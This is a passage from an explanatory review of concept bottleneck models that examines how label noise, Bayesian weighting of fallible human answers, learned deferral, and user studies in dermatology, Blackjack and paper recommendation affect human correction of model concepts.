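Random flips are unrealistic because annotators make more mistakes on some questions than on others. Penaloza and colleagues therefore ran a test in which the share of labels flipped depended on the CUB workers' own four-point confidence ratings. They flipped 10 percent of the labels with the highest rating, and 20, 30 and 40 percent at the three successively lower ratings.

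| Model | Clean labels, cross-entropy | Clean labels, CPO | Confidence-linked noise, cross-entropy | Confidence-linked noise, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 75.3% | 80.0% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| CEM | 80.0% | 80.7% | 70.4% | 75.7% |

CPO was more accurate in every comparison. For the CBM, its lead grew only from 4.7 points with clean labels to 6.0 with noisy ones. The CEM provides better evidence of robustness, as the lead there grew from 0.7 points to 5.3. The cross-entropy results also varied considerably between training runs.

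The test probably exaggerates how well confidence ratings predict errors. It is four times as likely to flip a label with the lowest rating as one with the highest, but in the audit of CUB, answers marked "definitely" agreed with the class-level labels only slightly more often than the others did.

In another test, the researchers changed labels within a group, for example from red wings to brown. With 40 percent of the groups changed, the CPO-trained CBM still reached 78.0 percent species accuracy, compared with 68.2 percent for cross-entropy. Its concept predictions declined much more. The researchers scored these by how often the model gives a picture with the concept a higher probability than a picture without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The score fell from 0.95 with clean labels to 0.70. As with the joint models above, species accuracy can stay stable while the concepts become unreliable.

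The corrections were all true, and they still helped models trained on randomly flipped labels, except at the highest noise levels. CPO-trained models usually responded better to them than models trained with cross-entropy. On AwA2, though, the cross-entropy models overtook the CPO models after roughly 8 to 15 corrections, even when the training labels were clean.

### Treating a prediction as a measurement

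*REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for errors after g has made them. Its model grades students' written answers. The concepts are the parts of a marking scheme, such as factual correctness and clarity, each with three or five levels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the concept labels, and three experts reviewed them.

REC-CBM treats each predicted score s, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a true score z plus a random error. If z varies around 0 with variance v and the error has variance σ², the best estimate of a single true score is

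ẑ = v / (v + σ²) × s.

With v = 0.09 and σ² = 0.03, the fraction is 0.75, so a predicted score of 0.8 becomes 0.6. The noisier the concept, the more its score shrinks. The full model also learns how concepts are related, so it can use a reliable score to adjust a less reliable one. A linear f then computes the grade from the adjusted scores. Removing the adjustment reduced grading accuracy by a small but fairly consistent amount.

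Zhao and colleagues simulated a teacher's edits by replacing the concept scores that the model was most confident about with the dataset's labels, deliberately wrong levels or random levels. The accuracies below are for the largest number of edits tested, except that correct edits had reached the values shown after two edits on the short answers and four on the reading questions. Several figures are approximate.

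| Task | No edits | Correct edits | Wrong edits | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short computer science answers | 70% | 75% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Essays | 64% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Reading comprehension answers | 72% | 75% | 28% | 28% |

Correct edits gained only 3 to 6 points. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model shrinks a teacher's score just as it shrinks its own. If the teacher raises a score from 0.4 to 0.8 in the example above, the adjusted score rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so a quarter of the correction is lost. Shrinking the scores keeps the model from overreacting when g is wrong, but it also weakens correct edits. The formula could use a smaller σ² for a reliable teacher, but REC-CBM uses the same value regardless of who supplied the score.

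Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because f learns from the shrunken scores and can partly compensate with larger weights. Zhao and colleagues add that f learned from averages over the levels a concept might have, such as 1.7 out of 2, so an exact 2 differs slightly from its training inputs. The order of the edits also matters, because the scores a model is most confident about are usually already right, which leaves a perfect teacher little to correct.

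Wrong edits lowered accuracy by over 30 points on every task, so the model tolerates noisy predictions but not a teacher who is always wrong. If accuracy rises in a straight line from the "wrong" column to the "correct" column as more edits are right, then roughly 85 percent of a teacher's edits would need to be correct on essays, 89 percent on short answers and 94 percent on reading questions to avoid lowering accuracy. Random edits did worse than this line predicts, so the real thresholds may be higher. But a real teacher would often be off by only one level, which should do less harm.

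### Which methods faced fallible answers

| Method | Doubt or errors in the training labels | Answers entered during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Simulated doubt and workers' confidence words | Simulated doubt, confidence words and real people's probabilities |
| SAM | Flipped labels | Correct answers |
| CPO | Random, confidence-linked and within-group errors | Correct answers |
| REC-CBM | No added errors | All correct, all wrong or random |

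Only Collins and colleagues used answers from people at test time.

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* found that ordinary CBMs trained on clean labels lost little accuracy when a few concept values were deliberately entered wrong, while those trained on flipped labels lost much more. Noisy labels might be expected to prepare a model for fallible users, because in independent training f learns from the labels themselves. If one in five is wrong, f has in effect practised with a user who is right 80 percent of the time. The models trained on flipped labels may have done worse partly because the noise also damaged g, leaving them with less correct information to offset the mistakes.

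CPO models may have had similar training, because Penaloza and colleagues used RandInt, which presumably inserted some wrong labels in the noisy experiments. It is unknown whether this makes the models more robust to a user's mistakes. A simple test would be to flip 20 percent of the answers entered at test time and plot the same curves again.

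## Deciding when to ask and how far to trust the answer

In most tests so far, the value a person enters replaces the model's estimate, regardless of the model's confidence or how often the person has been wrong. A system could instead treat the answer as evidence and combine it with the estimate. It could also ask only about concepts where the person is likely to be more accurate than the model.

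### Weighing an answer against an estimate

Suppose a model gives a concept a probability p of being present, and that its probabilities are calibrated, so one in ten of the concepts it rates at 0.1 is present. Suppose a person answers correctly with probability a, whether or not the concept is present. Assume that the person's errors are independent of the model's, given the truth. Among birds with striped chests, for example, the person errs equally often whether the model is right or wrong.

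The person can answer "present" in two ways. Either the concept is present and the person is right, which has probability p × a, or it is absent and the person is wrong, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − a). Bayes' rule takes the first as a share of the total:

P(present, given the answer "present") = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)).

If the model is 90 percent sure that a concept is absent, p is 0.1. When a person who is right 80 percent of the time says the concept is present, the probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31. The concept is still more likely absent than present, and overwriting the estimate with 1 would be wrong in about 69 of 100 such cases.

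The rule is simpler in odds, the probability of "present" divided by the probability of "absent". The answer "present" multiplies the odds by a / (1 − a), which is 4 for this person, and "absent" divides them by the same number. The answer "I can't see it" is equally likely whether the concept is present or absent, so it leaves the model's estimate unchanged.

The person's answer should prevail when it brings the probability above 0.5, which happens when the person's accuracy, a, exceeds the model's confidence in the opposite answer, 1 − p. In the running example, the model gives the striped chest a probability of 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for no stripes. If a user who is right 80 percent of the time reports stripes, the combined probability of stripes is exactly 0.5.

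Workers' "present" and "absent" answers can differ in reliability, so a single accuracy figure can be misleading. On the rough breakdown of CUB given earlier, workers answered "present" for 14 of every 20 concepts that the class-level labels mark as present, and for 12 of every 80 that the labels mark as absent. A "present" answer should therefore multiply the odds that the concept is present by 0.70 / 0.15 ≈ 4.7, and an "absent" answer should multiply them by 0.30 / 0.85 ≈ 0.35. Using the workers' overall accuracy of 82 percent for both answers would give 4.6 and 0.22, which puts too much trust in "absent".

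If the person gives a probability r instead of a yes or no, the formula also needs the base rate b, the share of all birds that have the feature:

combined odds = odds(p) × odds(r) / odds(b).

The division is needed because p and r both already include the base rate. Suppose the user gives a striped chest a probability of 0.7 and the model's prediction is 0.2. If half of all birds have striped chests, the combined probability is 0.37. If only one in five has them, it is 0.70, because the model's 0.2 is then just the base rate. The formula requires the user's probabilities to be calibrated too, and those given by the participants in CUB-S were only roughly calibrated.

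### When both find the same pictures hard

A shadow that looks like a stripe can mislead both the model and the person. The table shows 100 pictures for which the model is 90 percent sure that a concept is absent, so the concept is present in ten of them. The person makes 20 mistakes in each column, but in the second column more of those mistakes are on pictures that the model also gets wrong.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
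|---|---|---|
| Person's mistakes where the model is right | 18 of 90 | 14 of 90 |
| Person's mistakes where the model is wrong | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Concept present when the person says "present" | 8 of 26 (31%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Concept absent when both say "absent" | 72 of 74 (97%) | 76 of 82 (93%) |

When errors overlap, the simple form of Bayes' rule gives too much weight to both the person's objection and their agreement. But the model's answer should still be kept when the two disagree, because the model is right on 90 of these pictures and the person on 80. Comparing the person's accuracy, a, with the model's confidence does not require independent errors, provided that a is their accuracy on pictures like these.

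That condition is easy to violate. Suppose half the pictures are sharp and half are blurred, and a person is right on 95 percent of the sharp ones and 65 percent of the blurred ones, for an overall accuracy of 80 percent. On a blurred picture, the model is 70 percent sure that a concept is absent, but the person says it is present. Using the overall accuracy, the combined probability that the concept is present is 0.63, so the system accepts the person's answer. Using the accuracy for blurred pictures, the probability is 0.44, so the system keeps the model's prediction. The average is most misleading on uncertain cases, which a system is most likely to ask about.

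Methods for collecting labels often assume that answers are independent. *Efficient annotation cookbook* describes a standard model in which workers' answers are independent given the true label and each worker's skill, and a vision model can supply the starting probability. In *Lean Crowdsourcing*, Branson, Van Horn and Perona reduce repeated annotation by trusting a worker who agrees with a vision model. Such agreement is good evidence when a worker clicks on a body part, because two wrong clicks rarely land on the same spot. It is weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, because two wrong answers are always the same.

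### An early system that expected mistakes

Ten years before the first CBM paper, Steve Branson, Catherine Wah and colleagues built a bird-identification system that treated people's answers as unreliable. *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010) describes it as a visual version of Twenty Questions. A vision model gives each species a starting probability, and then someone who doesn't know the species answers the system's questions about the bird's visible features.

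Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, explain how a later version models the answers. For each species c, they estimate how often people describing it will say "yes" to a question:

P(yes | c) = (β × overall share of yes + number of yes answers for c) / (β + number of answers for c).

The constant β is the number of imaginary answers about an average bird that are added to the real ones, which keeps a few real answers from counting too much. For example, if 10 percent of all answers are "red belly" and β is 10, one of the imaginary answers is "red belly". If 45 of 60 workers gave that answer for a species, the estimate for that species is (1 + 45) / (10 + 60) = 0.66. If only two workers had described the species and both said "red belly", the estimate would be (1 + 2) / (10 + 2) = 0.25.

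The system then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each species. Suppose the vision model gives species A a probability of 0.3 and species B 0.7, and people say "red belly" for 60 percent of A's photographs and 10 percent of B's. If the user says "red belly", the probability of A rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the belly is really red. If half of all people call a rufous belly red, the system learns that "red" is a common answer for rufous birds, so the disagreement over words does little harm. Branson and colleagues also considered a version that needs fewer human answers. It learns how people answer for each feature and takes each species' features from a field guide. This version can add a species that no worker has described, but it usually does worse than the first when there are enough answers to learn from.

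Unreliable answers also affect which question to ask. The system picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the species, measured as entropy in bits. In the example above, the uncertainty before the question is 0.88 bits. If everyone said "red belly" for A and nobody did for B, one answer would remove all of it. With the actual rates of 60 and 10 percent, an answer removes only 0.19 bits on average, so a less striking feature that people describe consistently could be a better choice.

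The 2010 experiments used 6,033 photographs of 200 species and Mechanical Turk workers' answers to 25 questions. Hays reports in *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing* that the vision model alone was right 19 percent of the time, the workers' answers alone 66 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When users could stop as soon as the system showed the right species, the vision model cut the average number of questions from 11.11 to 6.43. Hays points out that this assumes users always recognise the right species when they see it.

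Perfect answers would have raised accuracy well above 66 percent. If every question split the remaining species in half, eight reliable yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify one species out of 200. On the later CUB dataset, the simulated oracle's answers lead to no errors. The comparison is rough because the photographs, questions and labels differ. Still, the people in this system supplied most of its accuracy, even though their answers were far from perfect.

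By 2014, the vision model alone identified 56.8 percent of the CUB photographs, and people needed an average of 20.5 seconds to reach the right species, compared with 58.4 seconds in a 2011 version. In a small test, expert birders named about 93 percent of the birds. Branson and colleagues explain that even experts often need the bird's song, behaviour or location.

The same method could be added to a CBM by using the CBM's species probabilities as the starting point. Answers would then bypass the label predictor f, avoiding the problems of leakage and encoding. The method assumes that the model's and the person's errors are independent given the species, but a young bird without stripes can mislead both.

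### A model with a "defer" output

A system that weighs answers must also decide when to ask for them. Learning to defer, introduced in 2018 for ordinary classifiers, trains a model to hand over cases that a person is more likely to get right. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* applies it to every concept and to the final label. A deferring model (DCBM) adds "defer" to each concept predictor's usual outputs, "present" and "absent". If "defer" scores highest, the model uses the person's answer unchanged. The label predictor can also defer, by asking the person to name the bird.

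The ideal loss counts mistakes and questions. For each concept, and for the label, it adds

- 1 if the model answers and is wrong
- λ if the model defers, plus 1 if the person is then wrong

The deferral cost λ lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the person's time. If the model's likelier answer is right with probability m and the person is right with probability h, answering costs 1 − m on average and deferring costs λ + 1 − h. The model should therefore defer only when

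h − m > λ.

For the knees in the robot experiment, the person's accuracy h was 0.8 and the model's confidence m was 0.5, so asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty for asking, λ, is below 0.3. This is the earlier comparison between h and m, with the penalty added.

A network can't learn directly from a count of mistakes, because the count stays the same under small changes to the weights. The researchers therefore use a smooth substitute. Write Ψ(k) for the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to output k. For one concept in one training picture, the loss is

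Ψ(truth) + (1 − λ) × [person right] × Ψ(defer) + λ × [person wrong] × (Ψ(present) + Ψ(absent)).

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which rewards the correct answer. The second rewards deferring on pictures where the person was right, though less as λ grows. When the person was wrong, the third moves probability from "defer" to the two ordinary answers without favouring the correct one.

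This works because cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs are proportional to their weights. Over many similar pictures, "defer" receives a total weight of (1 − λ) × h, and the likelier ordinary answer receives m + λ × (1 − h). "Defer" therefore gets the highest score when (1 − λ) × h > m + λ × (1 − h), which simplifies to the rule above, h − m > λ. With h = 0.8 and m = 0.7, the model defers at λ = 0.05 and answers for itself at λ = 0.15.

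The training data thus teach the model how accurate the person is on each kind of picture, which avoids the problem with average accuracy.

### What the theorem guarantees

The researchers prove that their loss is consistent, meaning that any parameters that minimise it also minimise the ideal loss. The proof adds up known results for single classifiers, and this is valid only if each classifier has parameters of its own. It leads to two conditions:

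- The concept predictors and the label predictor must train independently, so that label errors don't change how the model predicts concepts.
- The concept predictors must not share trainable parameters. In the image experiments, the researchers trained a shared network first, froze it, and then trained a small separate network for each concept on top.

Pugnana (2025), in *Paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025*, adds that the guarantee assumes independent concepts. If a user's answer about one wing colour makes another less likely, this doesn't affect the decision whether to ask about the other colour.

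The theorem concerns the lowest possible loss, which a real network trained on limited data may not reach. Joint training violates the theorem's first condition but gave almost the same results on artificial data, so the conditions may matter little in practice.

A bigger limitation is that the ideal loss counts every concept equally, so it penalizes a mistake about a concept that f ignores as much as one that changes the predicted species. The model therefore learns to query the person about concepts where the person is more accurate, even if the answer can't affect the label.

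### Results with perfect and fallible experts

The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025, and the figures here come from its first preprint. One experiment used 1,000 artificial examples and simulated experts who were right about the concepts 100, 80 or 60 percent of the time. Every model in the table could defer concepts to the expert, but not the label. The model in the first row had a penalty for deferring (λ = 0.5) and never asked the expert. The other rows show models with no penalty (λ = 0).

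| Expert on concepts | Share of concepts deferred | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asked | 0% | 83.9% | 82.6% |
| 100% accurate | 100% | 100% | 90.9% |
| 80% accurate | 58% | 87.9% | 82.1% |
| 60% accurate | 3% | 82.9% | 82.9% |

The middle expert was less accurate than the model on average, but deferring to that expert raised concept accuracy by four points because the model had learned where the expert was more accurate. Together they were more accurate than either alone. The model also learned to almost never defer to the weakest expert, a protection that overwriting lacks.

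Label accuracy, however, rose only with the perfect expert. Perfect answers raised concept accuracy by 16 points and label accuracy by 8. At that ratio, a four-point gain in concept accuracy might add about two points to label accuracy. Training runs vary by about that much, so a benefit that small could have gone unnoticed.

Penalizing queries worked well with the perfect expert. At λ = 0.2, the model queried the expert on about half of the concepts and still reached 97.4 percent concept accuracy and 88.5 percent label accuracy.

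A second experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as deer and cat, with labels from real people. The researchers added 16 concepts that can't separate every class. When the model could defer only concepts and always received correct answers, its label accuracy was 90.7 percent at λ = 0, compared with about 83 percent when λ was too high for it to ask. When it could also ask for the label, it did so for 18 percent of the photographs and reached 98.4 percent. If the concept list is incomplete, asking people for the label can be more useful than asking them about concepts.

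On CUB, the simulated person always knew the species but could be wrong about the concepts, with answers based on the original workers' confidence ratings. The preprint's captions contradict its text. According to the captions, people were always right about CUB's concepts but could be wrong about its species, and the reverse held for CIFAR-10H. The text is more credible, because human answers about concepts exist only for CUB and human answers about the label exist only for CIFAR-10H.

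At a λ of 0.05 or less, accuracy on CUB was close to 100 percent, but only because the model deferred to a person for the species of nearly every bird. At λ = 0.1, it still did so for about a quarter of the photographs. Models that could defer both concepts and species did not differ noticeably in accuracy from models that could defer only the species. The researchers conclude that deferring concepts to people who may be wrong brought no advantage.

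The rule predicts this, because the models got about 95 percent of the concepts right, whereas the workers' answers match the class-level labels about 82 percent of the time, so h − m is usually negative. But part of this gap arises because truthful answers about atypical birds contradict the class-level labels and count as wrong. Training on these labels teaches the model not to ask about such birds, even though they are where a person looking at the picture could add the most.

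The paper also illustrates deferral with a photograph of a sharp-tailed sparrow, for which the model deferred five of the 112 concepts. Deferring was reasonable because grass partly covers the bird's underparts, its beak isn't clearly cone-shaped and its back is hardly visible. The model chose the wrong species on its own and the right one when given simulated answers, some of them wrong. A real user would have the same obstructed view, though, and might do no better than the model.

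### What a model has to know about its user

*DeCoDe* (2025), which proposes another concept-based deferral system, criticizes many such systems for treating deferral to a person as a safe fallback, even though people differ in expertise and familiarity with the task. DCBMs avoid that assumption, but their loss requires a record of whether the person was right about each concept in each training photograph. CUB has 5,994 training photographs and 28 questions, so a complete record for one user would take about 168,000 answers.

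In practice, developers would pool answers from many people, as the CUB experiment did, and the model would learn when to trust an average annotator. That could work badly for the four dermatologists described earlier, one of whom judged pigment network very differently from the rest. The researchers list two of their assumptions as limitations. They assume a single expert, and they assume that concepts and labels take equal effort to provide, though naming a bird is usually harder than describing its belly.

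Weighing answers by Bayes' rule takes less data, because it needs only each person's accuracy, either overall or for each type of question. Even so, 25 answers from someone who is right 80 percent of the time give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 8 points, which is too imprecise to choose between that person and a model that is 85 percent sure. The smoothing that Branson and colleagues used for species would help with new users. If users average 80 percent, that average counts as 20 answers (β = 20) and a new user gets the first five questions right, the estimate is (16 + 5) / 25 = 84 percent instead of 100.

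These estimates also go out of date as users learn, get tired or switch to a sharper screen. Deferral changes the questions they face too, because a person who once described every picture now sees mostly the difficult ones. If the training records don't cover the conditions of use, the model's estimate of h is wrong, and neither the theorem nor Bayes' rule corrects for that.

Discounting answers also takes some control away from the user. In the first example, a user who clearly sees the feature enters 1, but the model uses 0.31. That is right on average for someone with that record, but wrong for a user with information the record doesn't reflect, such as a doctor who has examined the patient as well as the photograph. A DCBM also chooses the questions, so a user who notices a confident mistake can't fix it unless the interface accepts unrequested corrections.

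A designer could show the combined estimate next to the user's answer and let the user insist on that answer. A repeated answer is probably more reliable than a first one, since the user has looked again after seeing a different estimate. Some users will insist when they are wrong, so the designer would need records of real users to measure how much more reliable repeated answers are.

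## First studies with real users: document search, dermatology and Blackjack

In two studies, people edited a model's concepts before anyone had tested how well a person and a CBM decide together. Both reported clear gains, but the participants didn't have to judge whether a concept was present in a particular picture, so most of the difficulties described so far could not arise.

### Editing a profile of one's own interests

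*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) presents a recommender for research papers that works like a CBM. The recommender describes a user's interests with a short list of phrases, such as "passage retrieval", taken from papers the user likes, and ranks new papers by how well they match those phrases. Users can focus on, exclude, add or delete phrases.

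Twenty computer science researchers used the system and saved the papers they wanted to read. The experimenters scored each ranking by how close to the top it placed the saved papers. Editing raised the score for the top five papers from 50.9 to 74.8 out of 100, a relative gain of 47 percent. The score for the top 20 rose from 71.7 to 86.2, or 20 percent.

The same people also tried a system without concepts, where they could only choose which of their starting papers to use. Its scores rose by 18 to 40 percent, which was not significantly different from the gains from editing concepts. The comparison may understate the benefit of concepts, though, because users had already edited their concept lists before they saw the first ranking, deleting about five phrases and adding one on average.

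These users were also the final authority on what interested them, so they couldn't be wrong to delete a phrase from their own profile in the way that someone can be wrong when they mislabel a bird's chest.

### Removing concepts from a model

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) let users change the label predictor f itself. Their method adds a concept layer to an already trained network. A user can then set a concept's weight for one class to zero, which affects how the model classifies every future picture.

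The researchers trained models on misleading pictures. In one task, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test pictures had no cats. Thirty volunteers, most of whom worked in machine learning, saw the ten concepts that counted most towards "keyboard" and chose which to remove. Each volunteer did nine such tasks, spending about 34 seconds on each. The table shows average accuracy on the affected class.

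| Change to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random removal | 60.4% |
| Removal by volunteers | 71.9% |
| Automated greedy removal | 74.0% |
| Retraining on pictures like those in the test | 82.4% |

The greedy method repeatedly removed the concept whose removal raised test accuracy most, so it needed the test answers. The volunteers gained 9.9 points without those answers, compared with 12.0 for the greedy method.

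Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues later found the opposite of this result in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), although Furby and colleagues cite that study as having repeated it. Removal by users lowered accuracy from 82.2 to 73.3 percent. Random removal gave 74.1 percent and greedy removal 74.7, so the users' choices weren't the main problem.

The models in the repeat study may have had little to fix. They started 20 points higher than the originals, and in a separate test, removing the known misleading concept changed accuracy by only 0.02 points. The original gain may therefore depend on the models having learned to rely heavily on a false cue.

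Even where removal works, it is easier than correcting a prediction because people can do it without looking at a picture. They already know, for example, that a cat isn't part of a keyboard.

### A second opinion on skin lesions and card games

Furby and colleagues ran what they describe as the first studies of people and CBMs working on a task together. In the expert study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten SkinCon photographs. Each photograph showed either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model displayed its diagnosis and its estimates for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale".

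Each concept had a slider from 0 to 1, and moving it immediately updated the model's diagnosis. Half of the clinicians also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influenced a concept estimate.

In the lay study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack each. They played the first game alone and the other 14 with a model that suggested a move based on the cards. Its concepts included the dealer's first card and the total of the player's hand. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

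There were eight groups of 13 players. Four groups used an accurate model, and four used a less accurate one trained on cards with a different design for aces and sevens. For each model, one group saw only the suggested move, a second also saw the concepts, a third could edit the concepts, and a fourth had both sliders and saliency maps.

| Model | Concepts correct | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
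| Skin model, full test set | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| Skin model, the ten study images | not reported | 70% |
| Accurate Blackjack model | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Less accurate Blackjack model | 96.4% | 81.3% |

A later passage in the paper gives the Blackjack models' label accuracies as 99.8 and 96.4 percent, but these are their concept accuracies. The mistake matters for the less accurate model because that model suggests a wrong move almost one time in five.

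### Correcting errors and exploring the model

Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders. They made 93 edits on about 32 of the 120 images judged, and two clinicians made almost 60 of those edits. In the Blackjack study, 23 of the 52 players with sliders made 243 edits on about 60 moves. The 52 players played 728 games with the model, and each game had at least one move, so they made edits on no more than about 8 percent of their moves.

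Furby and colleagues classed an edit as correcting an error if the user changed the concept only once for that case and moved its slider to within 0.1 of either end. They classed all other edits as adjustment, which includes exploring how the model reacts.

| Group | Edits | Correcting | Exploring | Changed the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, sliders | 82 | 48 | 34 | 12 |
| Clinicians, sliders and maps | 11 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
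| Accurate Blackjack model, sliders | 55 | 11 | 44 | 8 |
| Accurate Blackjack model, sliders and maps | 29 | 0 | 29 | 5 |
| Less accurate Blackjack model, sliders | 73 | 47 | 26 | 8 |
| Less accurate Blackjack model, sliders and maps | 86 | 25 | 61 | 8 |

The clinicians made 48 corrections and 45 explorations. Blackjack players made 83 corrections and about twice as many explorations, 160. Corrections made up 45 percent of the edits to the less accurate model and 13 percent of the edits to the accurate one, as one would expect if players noticed mistakes.

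The rule can misclassify edits. If a clinician thinks a lesion is probably scaly and sets the slider to 0.7, the edit counts as exploration even though it is a sincere answer. If a player sets a concept to 1 out of curiosity and leaves it there, the edit counts as correcting an error.

Players made fewer edits per case as the session went on when the model had the concepts right, but kept making about two per case when it had them wrong. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that people first learn how the model behaves and then edit only where needed, though they acknowledge that some of the decline may be due to the novelty wearing off.

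Even so, players did not try to correct many of the model's errors. The 26 people who had sliders and the less accurate model played at least 364 moves. If the model erred as often as on its test set, it suggested at least 68 wrong moves. These players edited concepts on only about 40 moves, including some where the suggestion was right.

### More accurate concepts, but mostly not more accurate labels

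Furby and colleagues compared real edits with simulated ones by repeating Koh and colleagues' test with the values people had entered. Using only the cases that someone had edited, they measured the accuracy of the model's label after each edit. For the concepts, they measured precision, the share of concepts marked present that are present, and recall, the share of present concepts that are marked present.

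| Model | Effect on concepts | Effect on the model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Skin model | precision and recall rose or stayed level | close to unedited accuracy after one to three edits |
| Less accurate Blackjack model | precision and recall rose or stayed level | accuracy rose or stayed level |
| Accurate Blackjack model | precision fell; recall fell, then recovered | accuracy fell slightly, then sharply |

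The edits mostly made the concepts more accurate, but only the less accurate Blackjack model then gave noticeably better labels. Clinicians with saliency maps improved the model's accuracy with a single edit, but this result is uncertain because that group edited only about five images. The sharp fall for the accurate Blackjack model is also uncertain, because few players made that many edits.

The comparison of h and m from earlier sections predicts some of these results. When a model gets 99.8 percent of the concepts right, there is almost nothing to correct, so nearly any change introduces an error. The less accurate model made its mistakes on aces and sevens in an unfamiliar design, which people can read easily, so people were more accurate than the model on the concepts that needed correcting.

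For the skin images, "more accurate" means closer to SkinCon's labels, most of which come from a single dermatologist, so a clinician who disagreed with that dermatologist for good reason would have lowered the score.

### Did the teams decide better?

Clinicians diagnosed 78.3 percent of the images correctly, compared with 70 percent for the model. They identified 88.3 percent of the melanomas and 68.3 percent of the keratoses. Clinicians who used the sliders were right 78.6 percent of the time, and those who didn't were right 78.0 percent of the time. If using the sliders had no effect, a difference at least this large would be expected 46 percent of the time (p = 0.46).

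Clinicians with saliency maps scored 81.7 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for those without (p = 0.09). Nobody judged the images without the model, so it's unknown whether the model helped these clinicians, and they might have beaten it by the same margin working alone.

The Blackjack players chose the correct move 74.4 percent of the time in their first game, which they played without the model, and 83.6 percent of the time overall. The next table shows the results by group.

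| What players had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts as well | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, but didn't use them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and maps, but didn't use the sliders | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and maps, and used the sliders | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Showing the concepts raised accuracy by about five points on average compared with showing only the suggested move (p = 0.042). Editing had no clear effect. Players who edited were right 84.7 percent of the time, and all others 83.3 percent. The paper's table swaps these two figures, as the results for the separate groups show. Comparing players who edited with those who had no sliders gave a p-value of 0.27, and comparing them with those who had sliders but didn't use them gave 0.195.

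The largest difference in favour of editing was in the slider group with the less accurate model, where players who edited scored 84.3 percent and those who didn't scored 75.7 percent. But players chose whether to edit, and those who did may have been keener or better at Blackjack.

A fairer comparison is between players who had sliders and players who saw the same concepts without them. With the accurate model, players without sliders did best, at 91.0 percent, while those with sliders averaged between 83 and 87 percent. With the less accurate model, players without sliders scored 81.4 percent, between the scores of the two halves of the slider group. These results give little reason to think that adding sliders improved decisions.

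Even the benefit of showing concepts is uncertain. The tests were one-tailed, so they could detect a difference in only one direction, and a two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value of 0.042. The paper also reports ten such tests, and none has a p-value below 0.005, the threshold under a strict correction for that number.

### Signs of over-trust

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often clinicians agreed with the model. On the images they left unedited, clinicians chose the model's diagnosis 81.8 percent of the time, although it was right on only 70 percent of the study images. On the images they edited, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6 percent of the time (p = 0.03). The researchers conclude that clinicians who didn't edit trusted the model too much, and that editing brought trust closer to the level its accuracy justified.

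People tend to edit when they already disagree with the model, so agreement would be lower on edited images even if editing didn't influence anyone. The model may also have been right more often on the images that clinicians left alone.

How often people follow wrong advice is a better sign of over-trust, and the paper's totals allow a rough estimate. Over 120 judgements, the clinicians were right 94 times, the model was right 84 times, and the two agreed 93 times. If both were choosing between the same two diagnoses, the clinicians accepted about half of the model's 36 wrong answers and rejected about one in ten of its right ones. Some of these images may have been hard for everyone, and the clinicians might have made the same mistakes unaided, so accepting half of the errors is not clear evidence of over-trust.

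In the Blackjack study, players agreed with the model on 86.7 percent of the moves where they made edits and 77.1 percent of the moves where they did not. Furby and colleagues suspect over-trust in this study too, because agreement rose without a significant rise in accuracy. But for moves with edits, they counted a player as agreeing if the player's choice matched any label the model had shown, before or after the edits. A player who tries several slider positions sees more labels and has more chances to match one.

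Players agreed with the model's original suggestion almost equally often with edits (76.7 percent) and without (77.1 percent). Some players may have adjusted the sliders until the model suggested the move they already had in mind, which would not be trust in the usual sense.

With the accurate model, the larger problem was that players trusted it too little. They agreed with it on about 80 percent of their moves, although it was right on 98.9 percent of its test images. If it was as accurate in the study, they would have scored far higher by always following it. Some probably preferred their own playing style to the strategy guide's.

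The groups rated explanation quality similarly in the closing questionnaire. Players who saw only suggested moves gave scores of 0.71 and 0.74, and the groups that saw concepts gave scores between 0.74 and 0.78, on a scale where 0.68 is average.

### Why better concepts did not give better labels

Furby and colleagues think that people and models weigh concepts differently. A clinician may correct the feature that matters most in practice, while f gives it little weight. They cite earlier work in which models performed worse with concepts identified by people than with concepts the model identified itself. Only 14 of 93 edits in the expert study and 29 of 243 in the Blackjack study changed the model's label, which also fits this explanation.

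However, label changes can be rare even without any disagreement about what matters. Correcting an estimate that was nearly right, like the white throat in the running example, barely changes the prediction. In Blackjack, adding one point to a hand often leaves the best move the same. People also edited only two or three concepts per case, which may be too few for a large gain, as in the original bird test.

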